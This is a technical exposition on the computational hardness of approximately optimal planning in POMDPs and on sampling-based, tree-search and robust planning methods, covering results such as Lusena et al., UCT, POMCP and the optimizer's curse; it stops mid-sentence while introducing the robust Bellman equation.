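Complexity theorists have shown that, unless some widely believed conjectures are false, no fast method always finds a policy worth 99% of the best one for general POMDPs. The reduction from logical formulas to POMDPs does not by itself rule out such a method, which would be good enough for most decision-makers.

A near-optimal policy can have a relative or an additive guarantee. A relative guarantee means the policy's value is at least some fraction of the best value, such as 99% or 10%. An additive guarantee means its value is within a fixed amount of the best.

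### Making a small gap large

Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, rule out relative guarantees by repeating the hidden-clause test from the earlier reduction. In this version, the agent observes nothing, sets every variable itself, and passes if the hidden clause is true. If the formula can be true, the agent can pass with certainty. Otherwise, it passes with probability at most 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of clauses. With 10 clauses, that is at most 0.9.

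Lusena and colleagues then chain m² copies of the test, where m is the number of clauses, and give a reward of 1 only if the agent passes them all. With 10 clauses and so 100 copies, the best policy is still worth 1 if the formula can be satisfied, but at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, if it can't. A planner that guaranteed even 1% of the best value could be used to tell the two cases apart. The chain can be built in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time planner with any fixed relative guarantee would imply that P = NP.

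If the agent does receive observations, approximating the best value to within any constant factor in polynomial time is possible only if P = PSPACE. Lusena and colleagues use a theorem that Adi Shamir published in 1992 to turn any problem in PSPACE into a game against coin tosses that a good player wins either almost always or almost never. The agent sets some variables, sees the coin tosses set the others, and must then repeat the values as the process checks the formula. To keep the agent from cheating by changing its answers, the process stores the value of one variable, hidden from the agent, and gives no further reward if the agent contradicts it. The result concerns only the value of the best policy, because writing out the policy itself could take exponential time.

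The same paper shows that, among policies that depend only on the latest observation, finding one at least as good as the average is possible in polynomial time only if P = NP. In the proof, every policy earns either 1 or 0. If one policy in a million earns 1, the average is one in a million, and only that policy reaches it. A policy drawn at random would match the average in expectation but would almost always earn 0.

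Additive guarantees are no easier if rewards have no fixed upper limit, because multiplying every reward by a million turns an error of 1 into one millionth on the original scale. Rewards can't be scaled up this way if the total can't exceed 1, but *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) reports that later reductions showed that guaranteeing even a constant additive error is PSPACE-hard in that case. The paper also proves that some POMDPs probably have no near-optimal policy with a reasonably short description.

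Lusena and colleagues prove that, for compactly described MDPs, coming within a fixed amount of the best value is EXPTIME-hard. This rules out any polynomial-time method without relying on an unproven conjecture. But their construction uses rewards too large to write out in polynomially many digits, so the proof does not show how hard the problem is with modest rewards.

Lusena and colleagues stress that existing algorithms can still be both fast and close to optimal on many instances. They advise developers not to try to guarantee both speed and near-optimality, and argue that experiments may be the best way to judge an approximation method.

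### Approximate inference

A planner also has to work out what its observations imply about the hidden state. The exact calculation is intractable in a general belief network, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating it is NP-hard too. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) specifies that this result covers conditional probabilities and any absolute error below 1/2, even with a single observed variable and at most three direct influences on each variable. Always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2, and unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a smaller error.

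A fast algorithm that estimated conditional probabilities with an error below 1/2 would solve an NP-complete problem. Suppose the variables of a logical formula are fair coins, and the agent observes that the formula is true. It estimates the probability that the first variable is true. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the real probability is above 0, so some solution has that variable true. If the estimate is below 1/2, the real probability is below 1, so some solution has it false. The agent fixes the variable accordingly and moves on to the next. If the formula has a solution, this procedure finds one. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that a fast randomised estimator would work only if fast randomised algorithms existed for every problem in NP, which few theorists believe.

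The difficulty comes from conditioning on the observation. A program can estimate the unconditional probability of an event by simulating the network many times and counting how often the event occurs. To condition on the observation, the program has to discard every simulation that contradicts it. If only one setting in 2⁵⁰ makes the formula true, the program will discard practically all of its simulations.

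Relative accuracy is harder still, because the program must distinguish a tiny probability from zero. The number of simulations it needs grows as the probability shrinks and is infinite at zero. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) points out that even deciding whether this number is finite is NP-hard.

The same problem arises in cognitive science, where many researchers model perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference. Some answer the charge of intractability by saying that the brain only approximates the calculation. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this is not enough. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, which is the likeliest combination of truth values for a set of hypotheses, given some observations. This is NP-hard,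 and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the maximum, or one whose probability is at least q, for any q between 0 and 1.

Kwisthout and colleagues accept that approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well, but they argue that this happens only on a restricted class of inputs for which the problem is tractable. They want modellers to state the restriction. For instance, the most probable explanation is easy to compute exactly if the network has low tree-width, which roughly means that its connections resemble a tree.

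The objection has merit, but some restricted classes still require approximation. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, trace the hardness of approximation to extreme conditional probabilities, which are arbitrarily close to 0. Their algorithm works when the local variance bound is not too large. This bound is the largest ratio of highest to lowest conditional probability for any value of any variable. If a smoke alarm sounds with probability 0.9 in a fire and 0.01 otherwise, the ratio is 90. For a logical rule, with probabilities of 1 and 0, it is infinite. A disease whose probability ranges from 0.0001 to 0.0003 gives a ratio of only 3, so rare events do not make the bound large if they are about equally rare in all circumstances.

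If this ratio and the number of observed variables are both limited, a randomised algorithm can achieve any chosen relative accuracy in polynomial time. Kwisthout explains that exact calculation remains intractable under the same limit on the ratio. The limit on observed variables is hard to meet for an agent that acts over time, because it collects another observation at every step.

### Cutting off the distant future

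Discounting is a simpler way to shrink a planning problem. With a discount factor β, a reward t steps away is multiplied by βᵗ. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, all rewards after the first h steps are together worth at most βʰ/(1 − β). If β is 0.95 and the acceptable error is 0.1, h must satisfy 0.95ʰ × 20 ≤ 0.1, and the smallest such h is 104.

| Discount factor | Steps needed for an error of 0.1 | Steps needed for an error of 0.01 |
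|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 104 | 149 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 917 |

Ten times more accuracy requires relatively few extra steps, but a more patient agent has to look much further ahead. The cut-off also depends on a judgement that later rewards matter less. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 104 steps away counts for less than half a percent of an immediate one. An agent that cares equally about all times can't justify a cut-off this way.

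A search 104 steps deep is still infeasible, because even two actions and two observations give 4¹⁰⁴ histories, or about 4 × 10⁶². For a fixed discount factor, reward limit and error, the running time is polynomial in the number of actions and observations, but the exponent is 104. Lusena and colleagues' hardness results also hold with discounting, but they multiply the final reward by a number large enough to cancel the discount. A fixed reward limit rules this out, so their results are consistent with the polynomial running time.

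### Few reachable beliefs

The tree of histories contains a lot of repetition if different histories lead to similar beliefs. In *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007) measure this by the covering number, the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain every belief the agent could reach. Their algorithm searches the tree to a limited depth and keeps a list of the beliefs it has already evaluated at each level. When a new belief is close to one on the list, the algorithm reuses the old value and skips the branch below. The running time is polynomial in the covering number.

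The search can safely reuse a value computed for one belief at a nearby belief because nearby beliefs have similar values. With rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the best achievable values of two beliefs differ by at most 20 times the distance between them, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. Hsu and colleagues allow half the total error to come from reusing values and half from stopping the search at a finite depth. For a total error of 0.1, the search goes 117 steps deep and can reuse values only between beliefs within about 0.00013 of each other.

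Their motivating case is a test problem called Tag, in which a robot on a 29-cell grid chases a target that tends to move away from it. The robot knows its own position but sees the target only when they share a cell. The problem has 870 states and, when it appeared, was among the largest POMDPs anyone had attempted. Two years later, a program found an approximate solution in under a minute, and Hsu and colleagues later cut the time to under five seconds.

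The reachable beliefs in Tag vary in at least 860 dimensions, so the number of dimensions doesn't explain why it can be solved in five seconds. But the robot always knows its own position, so it is uncertain only about which of 29 cells the target occupies. This greatly reduces the covering number, which shows why Tag is easier than its 870 states suggest. The general formula that Hsu and colleagues derive still allows more than 10¹⁵⁰ balls at the radius calculated above, so the speed must also depend on which beliefs the program examines.

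Hsu and colleagues confirm that this choice is the hard part. A good policy may visit only a few of the beliefs an agent could reach. Given a set of points that covers those beliefs, an algorithm can approximate the best value in polynomial time. Without the set, the problem is NP-hard, even if the optimal policy has a compact description.

### Informative observations

Golowich and colleagues looked for a condition on the agent's sensors instead. They noticed that in the simplest hardness proofs the agent learns nothing about the hidden state, which is unusual in practice. Their condition, observability, requires different beliefs to produce different observation probabilities. For some γ above 0, the distance between the observation probabilities must be at least γ times the distance between the beliefs. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has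 γ = 1/2. The condition doesn't restrict how the state changes. Designers often can't control those changes, but they may be able to add or improve sensors.

If the condition holds, the agent's starting belief soon stops mattering. Golowich and colleagues prove that after t steps, an agent that started from a uniform belief is on average within (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ × S of the correct belief, where S is the number of states. A policy can therefore use only the recent past and still be nearly optimal. The resulting algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. For a problem of size 1,000, the quasi-polynomial n^(log₂ n), for example, is about 10³⁰, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

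The guarantee is still too weak to make such planning practical. With 100 states and γ = 1/2, the formula guarantees an expected distance below 0.1 only after 108 steps. Observability also requires at least as many possible observations as states, so with two actions there are at least 200¹⁰⁸ possible 108-step histories. Beliefs may converge sooner in a particular problem, but no algorithm can achieve polynomial time in general if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This is the conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula can be true takes exponential time in the worst case.

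Golowich and colleagues show that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, planning can take close to exponential time even when every two states produce different observation probabilities. Under this condition, agents with different beliefs about the state can still expect the same observations. Suppose the state consists of two hidden bits, and the sensor picks one at random and reports its position and value. Any two states then produce different observation probabilities, but an agent that thinks 00 and 11 are equally likely expects the same observations as one that thinks 01 and 10 are equally likely.

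*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces observability with a weaker condition that is easier to check. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some method of guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state. Finding the largest γ for which a given sensor is γ-observable is NP-hard, but linear programming finds the largest ρ, and the guessing method that achieves it, in polynomial time.

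If each guess has at least a 20% chance of being right, the chance that 21 guesses in a row are all wrong is below 1%. If the agent knew which guess was right, it could compute its current belief from that point and forget everything earlier. Because it doesn't know, the algorithm keeps a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. That summary is small enough for quasi-polynomial planning when ρ is fixed, even if the starting belief's influence fades slowly.

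The weaker condition can matter to an agent that is unsure what is valuable. Suppose the agent sees the state of the world exactly but learns about its g value hypotheses only when it asks. Between questions, two beliefs that differ only about the hypotheses lead to identical observations, so the problem is not observable for any γ above 0. It is still decodable, because the agent can name the visible state, pick a hypothesis at random, and be right with probability 1/g. The exponent in the running time then grows in proportion to g. That might be tolerable for five hypotheses, but 20 independent yes-or-no questions about value produce about a million hypotheses. The theorem would also need to be adapted, because Dobson and colleagues assume that the agent's observations determine its rewards.

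### Deciding how long to think

An agent that approximates must choose a method, a depth and a time to stop, and these choices also affect its results. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin et al., 2015) gives the example of a Mars rover planning its next move as a sandstorm approaches. More computation improves the plan but uses power, and the storm may arrive before the rover has finished. Metareasoning is the problem of deciding when further computation is useful enough to justify the time and resources it takes.

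Lin and colleagues treat the choice between acting and planning further as another MDP. Each of its states combines a state of the world with a configuration of the planning program, including the contents of its memory. At every step, the agent either takes the action given by its current plan or runs the program for one more instruction while the world continues to change.

For an MDP that lists its states, metareasoning is P-complete, and in general it takes at most polynomially longer than running the original planner to the end. That increase can still be large, since a planner that runs for a million instructions in a world with 1,000 states can produce a billion combined states of planner and world. Constructing this larger problem may require running the planner until it finishes, which defeats the purpose of deciding whether to run it. The agent also has to know in advance how its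 planner will behave. Because metareasoning itself takes time, the agent has to decide how much of it to do, which is another problem of the same kind. Lin and colleagues call this an infinite regress.

An agent can avoid an endless regress of deciding how long to deliberate by treating each step as its last chance to think. It estimates how much one more round of thinking would improve the plan, and continues only if the improvement is worth the extra computation. This is like deciding whether to ask a question about value, except that the information comes from the agent's own computation. However, the agent may reject a useful line of thought at the start if it would improve the plan only after several rounds.

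### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose bounded optimality as a different goal for the agent. A program is bounded optimal if, on a given machine and in a given class of environments, no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected value. If the rover has ten seconds before the storm, an exact planner that needs a minute scores badly, however good its answer would have been. A rule of thumb that sends the rover to shelter in one second may be the bounded-optimal program, even if it doesn't always choose the best action. Metareasoning also takes time, so a program should do it only as far as it improves the final result.

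A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so a best one exists. The designer has to find it, since the agent only runs the program it has. Even a 1,000-bit program has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and the designer has to estimate the expected value of each across the environments it might meet. Russell and Subramanian make this manageable by studying a class of program designs whose best configuration they can find efficiently. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any program on the original machine in all sufficiently hard cases. Under this standard, the designer doesn't have to account for every instruction, but still has to specify which environments the program will face and how likely each one is.

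## What sampling guarantees and what it misses

A program that can't add up every possible future can simulate a random sample of them and average their values. This takes little computation and is a reliable way to judge a policy someone has already chosen. It is less reliable for finding a good policy, and some of its errors don't shrink as the sample grows.

### Judging one policy

To simulate one future of a policy π, a program draws a value hypothesis i with probability P(i), plays out a history h under π as if that hypothesis were true, and scores the result with Uᵢ(h). The average score over many simulated futures is an estimate of V(π). Suppose every score lies between 0 and 1. According to Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, the probability that an average over m independent futures is wrong by more than ε is at most

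2e^(−2mε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, m has to be ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400.

The formula does not depend on the number of possible futures or value hypotheses, so a sample of 18,400 simulated futures gives the same guarantee at horizon 50 as at horizon 5. But making the error ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many futures.

### Choosing among many policies

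A program that compares N policies needs all N estimates to be accurate. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is badly wrong is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. Limiting each probability to 5%/N therefore keeps the total within the permitted 5%, and raises m to ln(2N/0.05)/(2ε²). Since N appears only inside the logarithm, m grows slowly as N increases.

| Policies compared | Futures needed (error 0.01, 95% confidence) |
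|---|---|
| 1 | 18,400 |
| 65,536 (one of four moves for each of eight observations) | 74,000 |
| 2¹⁰²³ (every policy at horizon 10, with two actions and two observations) | 3.6 million |
| 2^1,048,575 (the same at horizon 20) | 3.6 billion |

If every estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, the policy with the highest estimate is within 0.02 of the best, because its estimate may be up to 0.01 too high and the best policy's up to 0.01 too low.

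The 3.6 million futures are enough only if the program can replay each of them for every policy. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) shows how to do this. An ordinary simulator draws new random numbers on every run, but Ng and Jordan draw them in advance. Each scenario is a starting state and a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If an action leads to state A with probability 1/3 and otherwise to state B, the simulator moves to A whenever the next number on the list is at most 1/3. Each policy then has exactly one future in each scenario, and all policies are tested on the same random numbers. Most computer simulators can work this way because they already get their random numbers from a separate routine.

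*Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, by Kearns, Mansour and Ng, described an earlier method that stored a tree of simulated futures, with a branch for every action a policy might take. The size of each tree grew exponentially with the horizon, whereas a PEGASUS scenario needs only a fixed amount of randomness per step.

With the scenarios fixed, a policy's average score no longer depends on chance, and the program can look for the highest score with ordinary optimisation methods. Sampling makes the average easier to compute, but the search can still be intractable. In the hidden-clause test that Lusena and colleagues used, the only random step is the choice of clause. With ten clauses, a hundred random scenarios almost certainly include them all. The sample then contains the whole problem, but finding a policy that passes in every scenario still requires solving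 the formula, which is as hard as it was before sampling.

Ng and Jordan therefore search a restricted class of policies. To steer a simulated bicycle, for example, they compute the two controls from fifteen features of the state and adjust only the weights. The guarantee is relative to the best policy in the class, which may be much worse than the best policy overall. The restriction also keeps the sample small. If every complete policy is a candidate, the number of futures to sample grows exponentially with the horizon, as the last row of the table shows.

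### Sparse sampling

A planner can also avoid searching through complete policies by working out only the next action. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, do this for an agent that sees the current state:

1. For each action, the program calls the simulator C times and records the next states.
2. It repeats this from every recorded state, down to a chosen depth H, where it assigns a value of 0.
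3. It then works back up the tree. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the C next states, and the value of a state is the value of its best action.
4. The agent takes the best action at the top, observes the real next state and starts again.

The amount of computation needed doesn't depend on the number of states. If an action has a million possible outcomes, a hundred samples may give a very poor estimate of how likely each one is, but Kearns and colleagues point out that the planner needs only the average value of those outcomes, which a small sample estimates well.

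The number of simulator calls is roughly (kC)^H, where k is the number of actions. With 2 actions, 100 samples and 10 steps, that is 200¹⁰, or about 10²³. At a billion calls a second, one decision would take about three million years. For a problem with only 1,000 states, the ordinary backward calculation covers the same 10 steps in about 20 million operations.

Estimating the value of a single fixed policy takes only thousands of simulated futures because that value is one average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains why adding choices changes this. A tree with only chance or only choice reduces to a single average or a single maximum. When chance and choice alternate, the program has to finish the averages below a choice before it can take the maximum, which multiplies the samples at every level.

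The sample size of 100 is also far below what the theorem needs. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, no policy can be worth more than 10. To guarantee a value within 1 of the best, the formula from Kearns and colleagues requires a tree 79 steps deep and about 55 billion samples per action at each node. Nobody could run this, so a practical version must use smaller numbers and give up the guarantee.

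Kearns and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the computation. Discounting makes errors deep in the tree less important, so the program can take fewer samples there, which reduces the running time to about its square root. It can also merge nodes at the same level that represent the same state. The running time is still exponential in the horizon, and they prove that no planner with access only to a simulator can avoid this in general.

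### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on hopeless actions as on promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search puts most of its simulations where earlier ones went well. The best-known version is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. The program keeps a tree of the states it has examined, with a visit count and an average result for each action, and repeats four steps:

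1. Starting from the current state, it chooses the action with the highest value of average result + c√(ln N / n). Here N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of times it has tried the action there, and c is a constant.
2. It continues in this way until it reaches a state outside the tree.
3. It adds that state to the tree and plays on to the end with a simple default policy, such as random actions.
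4. It updates the counts and averages along the path with the total reward.

The square-root term is an exploration bonus. Suppose a program with c = 1 has visited a state 100 times. It has tried action A 90 times, with an average of 0.6, and action B 10 times, with an average of 0.5. The bonus is 0.23 for A and 0.68 for B, so the program tries B next. Each try of B lowers its bonus, so if B keeps doing badly, the program soon returns to A.

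The program can stop at any time and take the action that looks best. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the estimates converge to the correct values in MDPs with a finite horizon or discounting. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) describes how to calculate the number of simulations needed for a near-optimal choice with a chosen probability. The calculation requires an estimate of the smallest gap in value between a best action and an inferior one, but an agent that knew this gap would already know much of what the search is meant to find.

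Convergence can also take impractically long. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives an example, which I describe here with 20 steps. At each step the agent can stop or continue. Stopping at the first step pays 0.95, at the second 0.90, and so on, down to 0 at the twentieth. Continuing at all 20 steps pays 1. The payoffs are fixed and there are only 21 courses of action, so trying each once would find the best.

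Until UCT reaches the end for the first time, stopping at any earlier step looks at least 0.05 better than continuing. UCT therefore chooses "stop" at least as often as "continue" at each step, so each step needs at least twice as many visits as the next one. The last step needs two visits, because UCT tries stopping there first, so the eighth needs at least 8,192. For the steps before the eighth, the bonus is the main constraint. With the constant that Coquelin and Munos use, UCT can continue from a step for the nth time only after about e^(n/800) visits to that step. The seventh step then needs about 28,000 visits, the sixth about 10¹⁵, and the fifth a number with more than 800 billion digits.

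Coquelin and Munos are right that UCT can be impractically slow, although their printed derivation leaves out the doubling needed to start the exponential growth. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) extends this kind of result to the search used in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go.

In this example, every step towards the best outcome makes the immediate alternatives look worse. A long project that is worth nothing until it is finished has a similar structure. Coquelin and Munos propose a larger bonus near the top of the tree, which makes the worst case much milder but slows the program on easy problems. If every path on one side of the tree has a reward of 1 and every path on the other has a reward of 0, the modified program samples both sides almost equally often for a time exponential in the tree's depth.

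### Tree search with hidden states

POMCP (Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning) extends UCT to POMDPs. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, build the tree from histories of actions and observations instead of states. Each simulation starts from a state drawn at random from the agent's belief. The simulator tracks that state and returns observations, while the program chooses actions from the history alone, so the plan can't use information the real agent won't have.

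An exact belief may be too large to compute, so POMCP represents it by a collection of sampled states, called particles. After the agent acts and receives a real observation, POMCP picks a particle and simulates the action from it. If the simulated observation matches the real one, POMCP keeps the resulting state. It repeats this until it has enough new particles.

Kaelbling and colleagues' row of four squares shows how this works. Suppose 3,000 particles are divided equally among the three ordinary squares, and the agent moves east without seeing the goal. On average, 1,000 of the simulated moves reach the goal, and the program discards them. Of the other 2,000, about 200 end on the first square and 900 on each of the second and fourth. These proportions, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, match the exact calculation.

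The method works badly when the real observation is unlikely. If only one simulation in a million produces it, the program needs about a billion simulations to collect 1,000 particles. The same difficulty with conditioning makes approximate inference NP-hard. Over a long run, the particles may also end up representing only a few states, or none that fit the next observation. Silver and Veness call this particle deprivation and reduce it by adding random changes to existing particles.

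A particle can also include a value hypothesis. With 1,000 particles, a hypothesis of probability 0.001 has a 37% chance of being absent from the initial sample. If it is absent, the agent plans as if the hypothesis were impossible, and later evidence can't restore it unless the program explicitly adds it back.

Silver and Veness prove that the tree search's estimates converge to the optimal values over any finite horizon, assuming the belief is correct. But a particle approximation approaches the true belief only as the number of particles grows without limit.

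### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling plans for one hypothesis at a time instead of planning over beliefs. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It updates the probabilities at the end of the episode. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, trace this method to a proposal by Strens in 2000. If each hypothesis is an MDP with a manageable number of states, the agent only has to solve ordinary MDPs, which takes polynomial time, whereas treating the uncertainty exactly would require solving a POMDP.

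The guarantees limit regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) gives a bound that grows with the square root of elapsed time, so the average loss per step tends to zero. Osband and Van Roy reduced how quickly the bound grows with the number of states, making it about ten times smaller for a problem with 100 states.

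*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims that the method's leading rate matches the best that any algorithm can guarantee, whatever the prior, including priors in which all the rewards are correlated. Priors over value hypotheses usually have this property, because each hypothesis sets the rewards in many states.

All these bounds are averages over the prior, so, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, the agent may still learn slowly in some hard cases. They also guarantee little about a single decision. In the earlier example with two value hypotheses, asking first is worth 6 and acting without asking is worth 1. A posterior sampler never asks, because it treats the hypothesis it samples as certain and so sees nothing to learn. It acts with probability 0.7 and otherwise refrains, so its expected value is 0.7 × 1 =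 0.7, which is lower than the value of either asking first or always acting without asking.

If the agent faces the same choice repeatedly and sees the payoff whenever it acts, it learns which hypothesis is true the first time it acts. Its expected total regret is then about 9 however many times it faces the choice, which is negligible over a thousand episodes. This long-run guarantee doesn't help if the decision can't be repeated, or if the agent can't recover from the loss of 20 that acting brings under hypothesis 2.

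### The optimizer's curse

A method that chooses the option with the highest estimate tends to overestimate the value of that option. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. For example, suppose two options are both worth 50, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 40 or 60. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 60 with probability 3/4 and 40 with probability 1/4, so it averages 55.

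The effect grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler consider equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their figures: the best-looking of two options is overestimated by 0.56 standard deviations on average, rising to 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten.

The overestimate is smaller when some options really are better than others. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects an error in the original simulation and gives results for three options whose true values are equally spaced. The spacing and the overestimates are both measured in standard deviations of the estimates.

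| Distance between neighbouring options | Average overestimate | Probability of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The original figure for a distance of 1 was 0.22, less than half the corrected one.

The blog post *The optimizer's curse* says that the chosen option may still be the best choice given the available information, and that only its estimated value is too high. That holds if the options are alike and the agent has to take one of them, but not if the agent can refrain. Suppose ten actions are each worth −0.5, refraining is worth 0, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.04, so the agent will usually act and lose 0.5.

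Sparse sampling takes a maximum at every node. Averaging over many nodes removes much of the random error but none of the overestimate, which passes to the level above. PEGASUS reduces the problem by testing every policy with the same random numbers. Smith and Winkler note that positively correlated errors produce less disappointment, and in the example with two options, the overestimate disappears if both estimates are always high or low together.

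Replaying scenarios isn't enough if there are infinitely many options. Ng and Jordan describe a game in which every action wins 1 or loses 1 with equal probability. In their simulator, each action has its own set of random numbers that make it lose, and each set covers exactly half the range from 0 to 1. For any finite list of random numbers, some action's losing set contains none of them. That action wins in every scenario and appears to be worth 1, although its true value is 0. A simulator that used the same losing set for every action would avoid this, so the guarantee can depend on how the simulator is programmed, even when the problem is the same.

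A simple precaution is to test the chosen policy on new simulated futures. Because the program chose the policy without using them, another 18,400 would be enough to estimate its value to within 0.01. This corrects the estimate but can't recover a better policy that the program passed over.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation and pulls the noisier ones further. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 2 whose error has a standard deviation of 2 becomes 0.4, while an estimate of 1.2 whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5 becomes 0.96, so the second option now ranks higher. If the prior is right, choosing by the corrected estimates removes the curse. Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker may have no good source for the prior.

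### Rare disasters

If an event has a probability of one in a million, it takes about three million simulations to have a 95% chance of sampling it at least once. With 18,400 simulations, the chance is about 2%.

Suppose a policy normally gains 1 but has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10 million. Its expected value is about −9. Most samples of 18,400 futures contain no disaster, and in those the policy appears to be worth exactly 1. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it assumes scores between 0 and 1, so outcomes from −10 million to 1 have to be rescaled to fit. An error of 0.01 on that scale is an error of 100,000 on the original one. Reducing the error to 1 requires about 180 trillion simulations under Hoeffding's formula. Using the actual variance gives a more realistic figure of about 400 million, but this assumes that the planner already knows how likely the disaster is.

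Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed. The program simulates a modified world in which the disaster is more common, and weights each result by its true probability divided by its probability in the modified world. Suppose the disaster happens only if six independent parts all fail, each with probability 1/10. If the program raises each failure probability to 1/2, the disaster occurs in one run out of 64 on average. Each disaster has a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁶, or 0.000064, so the average estimate is 0.000064/64, which equals the true probability of one in a million. With 20,000 runs, about 310 end in disaster, and the estimate is usually within about 11% of the true probability. Ordinary simulation would need more than 300 million runs to be as accurate.

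The remedy is partial because someone has to know how the disaster can happen. If it can also happen through the failure of one part, with probability one in a million, and the program doesn't change that probability, 20,000 runs will probably never include that failure. The estimate will look precise but be only half the true figure. Different policies may also fail in different ways, so a modified world that works for one policy may be useless for another.

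Some tree-search methods account for rare losses when choosing which branches to explore. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) combines estimates of reward with confidence bounds on risk, and proves that the number of inferior choices grows only with the logarithm of the number of simulations. But that logarithm is multiplied by the sum of 1/gap² over every inferior action in the tree, where the gap is how much worse the action is than the best one. An action with a gap of 0.01 adds 10,000 to the sum.

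### Errors in the simulator

More simulations bring an estimate closer to the policy's value in the simulator, which may differ from its value in the world. Suppose a robot needs ten successful moves in a row, and the simulator gives each move a success probability of 0.9 when the true figure is 0.88. The true probability that all ten succeed is 0.28, but more simulations would bring the estimate closer to 0.35.

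Small errors in the probabilities can add up over a long horizon. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, and the probability of every event at each step is wrong by at most η, then the value of a policy over T steps is wrong by at most Tη. An error of 0.001 per step can distort the value by up to 0.1 over 100 steps, which is ten times the bound on sampling error from 18,400 futures.

Searching for the best policy makes this worse, because the simulator's mistakes can make a policy look better than it is, and the search favors such policies. If ten equally good policies have independent simulator errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the simulator overestimates the best-looking one by about 0.08 on average, even with unlimited sampling. Sampling new futures from the same simulator doesn't expose the problem, since they contain the same mistakes. To find it, the designer needs outside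 evidence, such as real trials or a simulator that someone else built on different assumptions.

Importance sampling has the same limitation. It can make an unlikely event more frequent in the sample, but only if the model includes that event. If the designers never thought of a kind of disaster, its probability in the simulator is zero, and reweighting cannot produce an example.

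## Guarantees against the worst plausible model

Simulating more futures doesn't correct errors in the simulator, such as giving each of a robot's moves a success probability of 0.9 when the true figure is 0.88. The planner can instead consider a range of models, say every success probability from 0.87 to 0.93, and judge each policy by its value under the worst of them. If the true model lies in that range, ten moves in a row succeed with probability at least 0.87¹⁰, or about 0.25. The true probability in this example is 0.88¹⁰, or about 0.28.

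*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) developed this idea for sequences of decisions. Planners usually estimate the probabilities in an MDP from limited data and treat the estimates as exact. Both papers warn that the resulting policy can be very sensitive to errors in those estimates.

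### The robust Bellman equation

A robust MDP has the same states, actions and rewards as an ordinary one, but for each action a in each state s, it has a set P(s, a) of possible probability distributions over the next state. Together these sets make up the uncertainty set. The value of a policy is its lowest expected total reward under any model in the uncertainty set, as if an opponent saw the policy and then picked the worst model for it. The robust policy is the one with the highest value.

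Iyengar proved that the backward calculation for MDPs still works if the opponent's choices are independent of each other. It needs one extra minimisation at each step:

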